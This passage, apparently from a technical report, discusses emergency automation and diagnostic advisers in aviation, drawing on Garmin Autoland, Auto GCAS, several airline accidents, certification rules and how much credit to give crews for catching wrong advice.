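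A single recommendation is therefore a good design when the system is very reliable, the right action rarely depends on facts the system lacks, and the crew has only seconds. Choosing a diversion airport usually meets each of these conditions less well than avoiding a collision does. The crew may have several minutes, and the best airport can depend on a passenger's condition or a smell of smoke that no sensor has reported. When there is time, the system could show the weather and runways first, let the crew name a preferred airport, and then show its own choice. If the aircraft began losing height quickly, the system could give its recommendation immediately.

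## In-service systems and accident investigations

Two systems now in service go beyond advice and fly the aircraft in an emergency. Garmin's Autoland lands a light aircraft or small business jet when the pilot cannot, and the US Air Force's Auto GCAS pulls up a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Neither system identifies which part of the aircraft has failed. Accident reports are the best sources of evidence on diagnosis in real flights, as they record what crews saw and how they interpreted it.

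### How Autoland starts

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a marked button. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots and controllers, lists three conditions that can also start it automatically: loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight, and a long period in which the pilot does nothing.

*Hands off*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, describes how the system progresses in stages to a landing when a disoriented pilot flies erratically. Software first nudges the controls to keep speed and bank angle within limits. If the pilot keeps resisting for a while, the autopilot levels the aircraft, and if nobody switches that off, Autoland begins. After a loss of pressure, a separate emergency descent mode turns the aircraft and descends, by default to 15,000 feet. Autoland takes over at that height unless somebody has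 cancelled the descent.

Autoland waits two minutes before taking control if it starts automatically, or at most ten seconds if someone starts it with the button. A pilot can cancel at any time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the yoke or the autopilot button on the panel. Autoland therefore acts unless the pilot cancels it, and it treats the lack of a cancellation as a sign that the pilot is incapacitated.

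### How it picks an airport, and what it leaves out

Autoland searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within fuel range if that is shorter. It ranks them on factors that include runway length and width, distance, terrain, wind and weather. The airport must have a published satellite-based approach. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that the system prefers airports with a control tower, and the British notice says Autoland is unlikely to choose an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

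The system then flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines. It broadcasts its plans by radio but can't follow a controller's instructions. It doesn't detect other aircraft or break off a landing if the runway is blocked. According to the FAA overview, it doesn't check notices of closed runways either. The later British notice says newer versions do, although not every equipped aircraft has them.

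Autoland does not diagnose the aircraft. In *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European aviation regulator, Franklin (2021) warns that the system may not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, has run out of fuel or has controls that cannot move freely. Some of the equipment around it does respond to faults. Garmin (2025) describes an autothrottle on the King Air 350, a twin-engine turboprop, that detects an engine failure and adjusts the other engine to hold the aircraft's speed. But Autoland has no damage model like the one in NASA's landing planner, and it plans a landing for an aircraft that still flies normally.

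### The landing in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The emergency descent and then Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

The FAA said it was investigating, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the NTSB was too. The published details come mostly from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, and from radio recordings. The operator's account is plausible, but the company is defending its crew's decision.

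According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks and remained able to fly. They left Autoland engaged because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored it and were ready to take over.

Autoland nevertheless broadcast to controllers and other pilots that there was a "pilot incapacitation". This was the system's only diagnosis, and it was wrong. The software inferred it because the crew had not cancelled Autoland, but a conscious crew that wants the help would not cancel it either. The phrase is part of a fixed message, so the pilots could correct it only by speaking over the radio themselves.

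Their radio was restricted too. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, one of the pilots was heard explaining that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. To change frequency, they would have had to cancel Autoland. The tower controller treated the aircraft as one without a radio and cleared it to land on any runway. The operator called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)". A crew could not let Autoland fly while they handled the radio and looked for the cause of the pressure loss.

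### Why a conscious crew changes the calculation

Garmin and the FAA built the safety case for Autoland on the assumption that the crew could not fly. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the chances of a good outcome are low once an aircraft has lost its pilot. Regulators therefore accepted lower reliability than they require of airliners' automatic landing systems.

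A hypothetical example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose Autoland would complete 99% of its landings. For a passenger beside an unconscious pilot, that is far better than the alternative. For a healthy crew who would land safely 999 times in 1,000, it would raise the risk of an accident tenfold. The King Air crew were somewhere between these two cases, with a working aircraft but bad weather and an unexplained fault. Nobody has good figures for either choice in those conditions.

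The aircraft's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation. The operator cited the pilots' legal authority to depart from the rules in an emergency. The Air Current also found that the manual's supplement on Autoland doesn't mention that the system can't go around. Pilots supervising a landing would want to know this, because they would have to take over if a vehicle drove onto the runway. The King Air's crew could see what the system was doing but may not have known when it was likely to fail.

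### What one activation can prove

The number of aircraft equipped with Garmin Autoland grew from more than 800 in mid-2024 to more than 2,500 in October 2026. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that nearly 250 of them were retrofitted with the system. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports one real-world activation among them.

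One success in one attempt says very little about reliability. A system that succeeded only one time in 20 would still have a 5% chance of getting its first landing right, so with the usual 95% confidence the Colorado flight rules out only success rates below 5%. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take

ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

successful landings without a failure. Garmin's test flights are much better evidence that the system can land an undamaged aircraft. The real activation adds that the triggers, the airport search and the landing worked together on an ordinary day in bad weather. It has not yet shown that Autoland can save an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious, since that has not happened.

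In King Air Magazine's *He Says, She Says*, a sceptical contributor calls Autoland a "solution looking for a problem", because more than 1,700 aircraft had carried it before anyone needed it. The low number of activations raises a fair question about cost, but it doesn't count against the system's safety, because pilots rarely become incapacitated and the fleet is new. It is also mildly reassuring about unwanted activations, although the count might omit any that a pilot cancelled within the two-minute wait.

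### Auto GCAS and the last possible moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) gives the pilot no time to approve its action. It compares the fighter's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, it starts an automatic recovery at the last instant before a collision would become unavoidable. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented, or fixed their attention on a target. The system does not have to diagnose which of these happened, because the same pull-up works for all of them. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system.

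A recovery system that doesn't need the pilot's consent can wait longer before acting. In a hypothetical example, a fighter is diving at 400 feet per second and needs 1,000 feet to pull out. An automatic recovery can begin just above 1,000 feet. If the system had to give the pilot three seconds to approve, it would have to request approval at 2,200 feet, because the aircraft would lose 1,200 feet during those three seconds. Fighter pilots often dive through that height on purpose, so many of the requests would be unnecessary.

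Unwanted activations matter more in automatic ground collision avoidance than in most safety systems. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper on the requirements, ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. An unnecessary pull-up during low-level combat flying could be dangerous, and pilots would be tempted to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes since 2010 to the path predictions, recoveries and height margins, partly to reduce such interruptions.

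The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The page is undated, but its total is higher than the 10 pilots and 9 F-16s that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, announced in May 2020. The laboratory doesn't publish a count of unwanted activations alongside the saves, so the system's benefits are clearer than its drawbacks. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, though this figure is not a measured result.

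These saves are stronger evidence than the Colorado landing. The system is designed to act only when the pilot has almost no time left, so most of these aircraft would probably have crashed without it. In Colorado, the King Air's pilots might have landed safely by hand.

For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year about how their trust in the system had formed. Trust affects whether pilots leave the system switched on, but not whether a particular pull-up is right, because nobody approves the pull-up beforehand.

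Auto GCAS is a good example of when a system should act without waiting for the crew, but its task is unusually easy. It can detect the danger from the aircraft's position and speed, one action corrects the problem, and the aircraft is still controllable. An engine fault has none of these advantages, as two airline accidents show.

### Two crews who shut down the working engine

In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left-hand engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 flying from London to Belfast. The crew felt heavy vibration, smelled burning and shut down the right-hand engine. The left-hand engine kept running until the final approach, when it lost most of its thrust. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, and 47 of the 126 people on board died. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in 1990 that the pilots had acted before taking in the engine instrument readings.

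The shuddering stopped as the crew throttled back the right engine, which seemed to confirm their choice. They had disconnected the autothrottle to do this, which allowed the damaged left engine to settle at a lower power and stop surging. The crew had in effect carried out an active diagnosis, but because their action changed both engines at once, they could not tell from the result which was at fault. The left engine's vibration gauge still showed a high reading. People in the cabin had seen flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots.

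The chain failed at diagnosis, and again when the crew monitored the result. A diagnostic adviser could plausibly have helped, although this is an inference and not a finding of the investigation. The engine readings already contained the evidence, and a program that compared the two engines would have favoured a fault on the left. If its model included the effect of disconnecting the autothrottle, it could also have warned that the end of the vibration was weak evidence.

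TransAsia Flight 235 is a harder case for such an adviser. In February 2015, the ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, had just taken off from Taipei when a faulty electrical connection caused the right propeller to feather and stop producing thrust. The cockpit display showed a flameout warning for the right engine. Within seconds, the captain began to pull back the left power lever, and the crew then shut down the left engine. They realised the mistake too late to restart it. The aircraft stalled and hit a road viaduct before crashing into a river, and 43 of the 58 people on board died.

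Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council found in its 2016 report that the pilots had not followed the procedure for identifying the failed engine. The display wrongly indicated that the right engine had stopped running, but it correctly identified which side had the problem, which was all the crew needed to know at that moment. When the captain moved the lever, the other pilot asked for a cross-check, but the captain carried on.

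The system had therefore diagnosed and presented the fault well enough, but the crew did not use the diagnosis or carry out the action correctly. Another message naming the right engine would probably have added little. By inference, a check on the pilot's own action might have helped more. Software that detected the left lever moving could have warned that the left engine was providing all the thrust.

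A stronger version would block the engine shutdown. This would have stopped the error in Taipei, but it could be fatal if the engine that the software had classified as healthy was on fire. A warning, or a second deliberate movement before the shutdown, would leave the decision to the crew. It would still take a second or two, and Flight 235 crashed only about two minutes after the first warning.

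### Automation that believed one sensor

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software itself acted on a wrong reading. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

Each aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down, used only one at a time. Indonesian investigators found in their 2019 final report that the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was reading 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after takeoff, while the right sensor showed about 15.

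Comparing the two sensors' readings would have revealed the conflict immediately, though not which sensor was wrong, since two disagreeing instruments form an ambiguity group of two. MCAS could still have stayed off whenever the readings disagreed, because the aircraft could fly without it.

Software could also have gone further and found the false sensor. In steady flight with the wings level and little vertical wind,

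angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − climb angle.

If the nose is 10 degrees above the horizon and the angle of attack is 75 degrees, the aircraft must be descending at an angle of about 65 degrees. An altimeter showing a climb contradicts this, so the 75-degree reading is false. The aircraft carried the instruments needed for this check.

Of the eight steps, MCAS went straight from detection to execution, without diagnosis of the high reading or crew approval. The contributing factors in the Indonesian report include the reliance on a single sensor and the absence of an alert that should have warned the Lion Air pilots that the two sensors disagreed. The alert never appeared because Boeing had not enabled it correctly. Regulators later changed certification rules in response to the accidents.

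A diagnostic adviser could plausibly have helped both crews, a view supported by the NTSB's recommendation for such tools. It would have had to identify the faulty sensor, tell the pilots to disregard the stall warning, and direct them to the switches that cut off the electric trim. Even that might not have been enough for the Ethiopian crew, who used the switches but could not turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed and switched the electric trim back on. Useful advice would also have needed to mention speed. An adviser that relied on the faulty left sensor would have wrongly warned of an imminent stall.

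The Ethiopian case also shows that a crew can act without a complete diagnosis. It would have been enough for the pilots to know that the sensor was wrong, even if they didn't know why. Ethiopian investigators attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, while the NTSB argued that the sensor had probably hit a bird or some other object. They still disagreed after having several years to study the flight recorders.

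### Many alerts from one burst engine

In November 2010, a turbine disc burst in the left inner engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, a few minutes after it left Singapore. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged wiring, hydraulics and fuel tanks, but nobody on board was hurt. The crew then received a great many alerts, mostly true, about the electrical system, flight controls, brakes, landing gear and other engines. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the crew took about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures.

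Five pilots, three of them captains, happened to be in the cockpit, so some could work on the problem while others flew. One went into the cabin to look at the wing. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out that the tail camera view on the passengers' screens seemed to show fluid trailing from the wing.

The crew did not follow the displayed instruction to transfer fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, because they doubted the integrity of the damaged fuel system. Diagnosis and presentation were the weak steps. The alerts listed each system's losses one at a time, so the pilots had to work out how the losses were connected and which procedures were still safe.

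Abbott's DRAPhyS program modeled which parts lie close together, so a larger version might have grouped most of these alerts under one burst engine. This would presumably have saved the crew time, but how much is uncertain, because the fragments' paths depended on chance and each damaged system still needed attention. The program would also have needed to accept as input what the pilots had seen through the windows.

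Checking the landing with a model was also difficult. The pilots entered the damage into a program that calculates landing distance, and at first it returned no result. They knew the runway was dry, so they removed the entries for a wet one. The program then predicted that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare on the 4,000-metre runway. Before landing, the pilots also tested the aircraft's handling at a safe height. The aircraft stopped with about 150 metres left. Their experience supports giving pilots a model whose assumptions they can inspect and change, rather than one that returns only "no suitable runway".

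### A fire and the nearer airport

In September 2010, about 22 minutes after UPS Flight 6 left Dubai, a fire alarm sounded from the main cargo deck of the Boeing 747 freighter, whose cargo included lithium batteries. The crew then faced an important decision about where to land. A controller told them that Doha was about 100 nautical miles away, but the captain chose to return to Dubai, which was farther. Smoke soon filled the cockpit, and the captain became incapacitated after his oxygen supply failed. The first officer could not see the instruments well enough to land. The aircraft passed over Dubai's airport too high and crashed, killing both pilots.

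The United Arab Emirates' General Civil Aviation Authority published its final report in 2013. The aircraft crashed about 29 minutes after the alarm. Flying the 100 nautical miles to Doha at an average of 350 knots would have taken about 17 minutes, so the crew might have reached it within that time. This rough estimate does not show that they would have survived, because the fire had damaged the flight controls and the smoke would have been just as thick on the way to Doha.

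The error was in proposing a recovery action, which the captain did while the fire still seemed manageable. This suggests that an adviser could have helped in the first minute by ranking the airports by time to landing and assuming the worst about the fire. The calculation is the same as for the airliner with low oil pressure.

Once the smoke thickened, nobody could have read advice on a screen. A system like Autoland is meant for that situation because it works without anyone seeing the instruments. But it also needs working flight controls, and the fire was damaging them on this aircraft.

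### The faults that leave no report

These accidents, particularly Kegworth and the 737 MAX crashes, suggest that diagnostic advice is valuable. But they are a poor guide to how often it would help, because investigations begin when something has gone badly wrong. When a crew correctly identifies the faulty engine, shuts it down and lands, the only record may be an entry in a maintenance log.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 engine malfunctions, crews choose the right engine in 995 and the wrong one in 5, and two of those 5 flights crash. Someone who reads only the two accident reports will conclude that crews always pick the wrong engine and that an adviser would always help.

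Suppose an adviser prevents all five errors, but its own mistakes mislead crews in 1% of the other 995 cases. It would prevent five wrong shutdowns and cause about ten. Accident files don't cover those 995 flights, so investigators cannot use them to detect this harm, but the crashes in Pritchett's helicopter experiment show that such harm can occur.

With hindsight, an investigator can see that the vibration gauge pointed to the failed engine. An advisory system in flight would have had to pick out that gauge from all the other readings, without raising false alarms on the many flights where a gauge was briefly high for a harmless reason.

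A fault that a crew handles well can go unrecorded, as happened with the Lion Air aircraft. According to the Indonesian report, the crew who landed it safely the evening before the crash did not write in the log that the stall warning had stayed on or that they had switched off the electric trim. The engineers who worked on the aircraft overnight and the crew who flew it the next morning therefore did not know about symptoms that might have led them to the sensor. The details of the earlier flight are known mainly because the crash was investigated.

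Counts of saves are selective in the other direction. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports how many pilots Auto GCAS has saved, but readers cannot compare that number with the number of unnecessary pull-ups. A fair record would include both, along with all the flights on which the system did not activate.

Airlines could collect some of this evidence without showing the software's advice to crews. They could run the software on recorded data from ordinary flights, including those with minor malfunctions, and compare its diagnoses with what mechanics later found. This would show roughly how often the software misses faults and raises false alarms in normal service. It would not show how pilots respond to the advice, and the data would still lack very rare emergencies.

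## What certification demands of the system and of the crew

Before an airline can fly with a recovery adviser, the manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the aircraft is safe enough with it installed. The manufacturer presents a structured argument that each dangerous failure is rare enough or mild enough, and supports each claim with analysis, tests or service records. Unlike accident files, this argument can cover failures that have never happened. It also depends on assumptions, and for an adviser the most important is how often the crew will notice wrong advice.

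### How rare a failure has to be

In the US, the general safety rule for systems on large aircraft is 14 CFR 25.1309. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, links the allowable probability of a failure to the severity of its effects.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour, to an order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
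| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The target for a catastrophic failure condition is no more than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A failure at the target rate would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once across the fleet. The target applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, so an aircraft with many of them has a higher total risk.

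No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Failures with a common cause count as a single failure, and the FAA's examples include a sensor that supplies several systems. An adviser and a cockpit gauge that read the same oil-pressure sensor are therefore not two independent sources.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has an equivalent rule, CS 25.1309. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024, changed the American rule to bring it closer to the European one. Most of the remaining differences are in wording or structure. The change also tightened the rules on latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur.

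Latent failures matter for an adviser because it may go unused for thousands of hours. Suppose a part it needs fails on average once in 100,000 hours and a self-test checks it every 100 hours. When an engine fault occurs, the chance that the part has already failed is then at most about 1 in 1,000, the limit the FAA normally accepts. Without the self-test, the crew might discover the failure only when they needed the advice.

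### What the rules require of advice

The alerting rule, 25.1322, covers the content of alerts as well as their colours and sounds. As the NTSB quotes it, an alert must give the crew the information to identify the condition and determine the appropriate actions, and they must be able to understand it even when several alerts appear together. An alert that said only to shut down the left engine would give the crew the action but not the information to identify the condition, which the rule also requires.

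The FAA also expects indications to be timely and unambiguous. A warning has to come while the crew can still prevent the catastrophe. The "unambiguous" requirement is hard to apply to diagnosis, because the evidence sometimes fits several faults equally well (an ambiguity group). A sensible reading is that the display should show that uncertainty clearly rather than name one fault and hide the others.

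CATA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018), a document from a group of certification authorities, describes rule 25.1302 as covering human-factors design and the management of crew errors. The rule requires equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also let the crew manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect in service.

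A pilot who accepts a wrong proposal from an adviser should be able to discover the mistake and recover from it. The Cranfield and Rolls-Royce shutdown assistant would need work on this point, because it switched off and left a checklist half-finished when a pilot intervened. According to the guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, findings may vary with a system's novelty, complexity and integration. A diagnostic adviser would rate highly on all three, so its maker should expect close scrutiny.

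### An adviser that picks the wrong engine

Consider a hypothetical adviser on a twin-engine airliner. It diagnoses engine faults and recommends a shutdown, and it acts only with the pilot's consent.

The adviser can fail the crew in three ways. It may give no advice, in which case the crew goes back to the checklist. It may recommend shutting down an engine when both are healthy, which leaves the aircraft with one running engine. Or it may recommend shutting down the healthy engine when the other is failing. The last failure counts as catastrophic here because it could leave the aircraft with no thrust, so it sets the hardest target to meet.

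Suppose a serious engine fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. Let q be the share of these faults for which the adviser picks the wrong engine, and m the share of its errors that the crew miss. The target is then

10⁻⁵ × q × m ≤ 10⁻⁹, which means q × m ≤ 10⁻⁴.

| Share of errors the crew catch | Wrong diagnoses the adviser may make |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 57% | 1 in 4,300 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
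| 99% | 1 in 100 |

The 57% is the rate at which students in the life-support experiment caught the wrong diagnosis. It is only an illustration, since the students were not pilots and the fault was not in an engine.

Crediting the crew with catching 99% of the adviser's errors lets the adviser be wrong 100 times as often as it could be without that credit. If the manufacturer relies on that figure but real crews catch only 57%, wrong shutdowns will occur at 43 times the permitted rate. The software would still pass every test the manufacturer had set for it.

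The catch rate must also be measured on the errors the adviser actually makes. For example, nine in ten of its errors might be obvious, and crews might catch 99% of them. The rest might come from a false sensor reading that also appears on the crew's gauges, and crews might catch only 20% of those. Overall, crews would catch about 91% of the errors, and the false reading would cause about 90% of the ones they missed. A simulator study that used only the obvious errors would give a catch rate of 99%.

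### Credit for the crew is all or nothing

The FAA considers it infeasible at present to put numbers on the probability of crew errors, so the manufacturer instead has to show that the aircraft provides the indications, that crews will recognise them, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Specialists review the case, and complex situations may need simulator or flight tests. If the crew's task passes this evaluation, the safety analysis can assume that the crew will perform it satisfactorily.

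Giving the crew full credit sets m to zero in the calculation. The wrong recommendation might then count only as extra work for the crew, perhaps a major failure condition with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Serious engine faults are already that rare in this example, so an adviser that picked the wrong engine every time would still meet the limit. The probability target therefore does little to constrain the adviser, although no regulator would approve such a system, because other rules require it to work properly.

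The severity class also determines how carefully engineers must develop the software. Software has no failure rate like a pump's, because a mistake in its code is there from the first flight. Manufacturers therefore use development assurance, a process for writing requirements, tracing them to the code and checking both. Under DO-178, the usual standard for airborne software, a function whose failure would be catastrophic goes in level A, while one whose failure would be major goes in level C and needs less checking. If engineers make an optimistic assumption about how well the crew will catch the software's errors, the software therefore gets less checking during development.

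The FAA says that crew action should not replace proper system design, and that manufacturers should consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. When manufacturers can't validate a critical assumption, they should build extra caution into the design or the analysis. If there is no data on how often pilots catch a new advisory system's errors, the cautious assumption would be that they catch none.

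Evidence for partial credit would be expensive but possible to obtain. To show with 95% confidence that crews catch at least 90% of wrong diagnoses, a manufacturer would need to present a wrong diagnosis to 29 crews and have every crew catch it. If one crew missed it, the manufacturer would have to test more crews. Each crew can usefully be tested only once, because pilots who have seen the adviser fail will watch it more closely.

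Without any credit, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 error-free diagnoses to support an error rate of 1 in 10,000. A computer can easily run that many simulated faults, though injected faults have their usual limits, so doing both kinds of test would be reasonable.

### Changes after the 737 MAX

According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed in its safety assessment of the 737 MAX that pilots would respond promptly to unwanted control inputs and follow the procedures they had memorised. It also assumed that they could counter those inputs with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. On this basis, Boeing classed unwanted stabilizer movement as major. The ban on single failures covers only those with catastrophic effects, so it did not rule out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause that movement.

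The assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, so the weakness went beyond one manufacturer. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019 and asked the FAA to develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots.

Congress passed a certification reform law in 2020. The FAA (2021) described research in response, including a planned literature review of how long pilots take to respond to alerts. Its 2024 guidance follows the law's instruction to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. If the crew might not respond as expected in the time available, the manufacturer must work out which tasks or systems to change.

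In a memorandum, *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, EASA proposed a more detailed method that covers how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure, which existing guidance had left out. According to FlightGlobal, EASA wrote that most applicants "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that their assumptions are valid. The proposal called for, at a minimum, a documented process with traceable evidence.

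In other guidance, for aircraft already in service, EASA wants manufacturers to analyse reported events for crew behaviour that differs from what they assumed during certification, and to assess the effect on safety. For an adviser, this could mean recording every proposal and the pilot's response, then checking which proposals were right. If crews accepted nearly all of the wrong ones, the manufacturer would have to revisit its original certification argument.

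Manufacturers have also published methods through the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). GAMA (2023) made 15 recommendations based on reports about the 737 MAX, including some on crew assumptions and response times. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) gives a way to identify likely errors, judge their severity and validate the results. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* also lists a December 2025 guide on choosing representative pilots for certification tests. The choice of pilots matters when testing an adviser, because a company test pilot who knows the system's weak points will probably catch more of its errors than an airline pilot on a night flight.

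Together, these changes make it harder to assume, without checking, that the crew will respond promptly and correctly. The credit given for that response is still all-or-nothing rather than based on a measured catch rate.

### Software that learns or searches

Development assurance works best when engineers can write down exactly what a program should do. A landing planner that searches thousands of routes uses ordinary code, but engineers cannot test every combination of damage, weather and position. A learned classifier is even harder to assure, because much of its behaviour comes from training data, and reviewers have no written rule to trace when they check how it recognises a damaged propeller.

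EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works with a person in a team, and level 3 is advanced automation. The engine adviser would be level 1 if it only made recommendations, and probably level 2 if it also carried out the shutdown after the pilot approved.

In November 2025 EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness for consultation. It covered levels 1 and 2 and was meant to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. The proposal does not bind manufacturers, but it gives them a good idea of the evidence EASA is likely to want.

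The FAA's AI safety roadmap, also from 2024, separates systems that engineers train and then freeze from those that keep learning in service. It favours starting with frozen systems, which makes sense because the program in service is still the one that was tested. A diagnosis network whose last layer adapts in flight would be much harder to approve. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it.

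The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked jointly on a development process for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983/ED-324), which was still a draft in 2025. It focuses on models trained before use and covers data and training much as older standards cover requirements and code.

ASTM's practice F3269, first issued in 2017 and revised in 2021, is based on runtime assurance. This approach suits a planner that outputs a flight path, because a monitor can check height, speed and bank angle.

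Monitoring suits advice less well. A monitor with sensors independent of the adviser's could flag a recommendation to shut down the only engine producing thrust, but it has no simple limit to apply to the choice of an airport. For that choice, the safety argument again depends on the quality of the planner and the attention of the crew.

### Flying with fewer pilots

The credit given to a crew normally assumes two pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

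A study commissioned by EASA, which reported in 2025, found too little evidence that one pilot alone during cruise would be as safe as two in present cockpits. The concerns included the pilot becoming incapacitated, falling asleep or being unable to think clearly just after waking, and the loss of cross-checking.

Airbus and Dassault had both worked on the idea of one pilot in the cruise. Supporters argue that cruise is usually quiet, that planned rest could leave both pilots fresher for landing, and that better automation could make up for the resting pilot's absence. Pilots' associations, including the European Cockpit Association and the Air Line Pilots Association in the US, oppose the idea and treat the second pilot as a safety system. Both sides have a commercial or employment interest in the outcome. The study supports the associations on present cockpits but does not settle whether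 a new cockpit designed for the purpose could do better.

If each pilot would independently catch 57% of the engine adviser's wrong diagnoses, two pilots would catch about 82%. Removing one pilot would more than double the share that gets through, so the adviser would have to make less than half as many wrong diagnoses to compensate. Real pilots are not independent, since they see the same display and talk to each other. A second pilot also does not always prevent an error. On TransAsia Flight 235, a request for a cross-check was ignored.

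*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report by Honeywell and SRI International for NASA, explains why operating with a smaller crew is difficult to certify. Present safety arguments rely on automation handing control to a human when something goes wrong. With fewer people available, automation has to take over some of the human's role in keeping the aircraft safe. The software's estimate of the aircraft's state may also differ from the pilot's understanding of it, with nobody else in the cockpit to notice.

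One proposal bases the software's requirements on what two pilots do for each other, such as monitoring instruments, working through checklists and talking to controllers. It then calls for an assurance case, which sets out each safety claim with the argument and evidence for it. The case would include claims about the crew as well as the software, so "the pilot will reject a wrong shutdown" would need its own evidence, just like "the software identifies the failed engine".

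### Tracing errors between the adviser and the pilot

A broad claim about the pilot is hard to test until engineers break it into steps. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes how to do this early in design. Engineers draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, they apply a general list of possible failures, adapted to the system, and trace each failure to its causes and effects.

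The worked example is an imaginary program that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. In one branch, the controller cannot understand a recommendation in time. The cause could be data at the edge of what the program was designed for, or a recommendation that keeps changing when the inputs change slightly. The controller might then start ignoring the program, or accept its advice without understanding it. The same method applied to the engine adviser might give the following.

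| Failure at the exchange | Possible cause | What the pilot might do | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named engine keeps changing | Readings near a threshold | Ignore later advice that is correct | Vary the readings slightly and watch the output |
| The advice is wrong but looks certain | A fault outside the model | Approve the shutdown | Give unprepared crews a wrong diagnosis |
| The explanation takes too long to read | Too much detail | Approve it unread | Measure reading time during an emergency |
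| The pilot's approval comes too late | The aircraft's state has changed | Carry out advice that is out of date | Delay the response in a simulator |

Larwood and colleagues don't claim that their list of failures is complete, and they tested their method only on an illustrative example. The method cannot produce a catch rate, but it can show engineers which rates they need to measure. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the advice they accept, which would fit with EASA's interest in crew behaviour after certification.

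Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a general framework for human oversight, divide the catching of errors more finely. It depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the person is able to identify it, and whether the available interventions work. In the engine example, suppose the instruments reveal 90% of wrong diagnoses, pilots notice 70% of those, and 90% of the pilots who notice can still prevent the shutdown. The overall catch rate is

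0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57.

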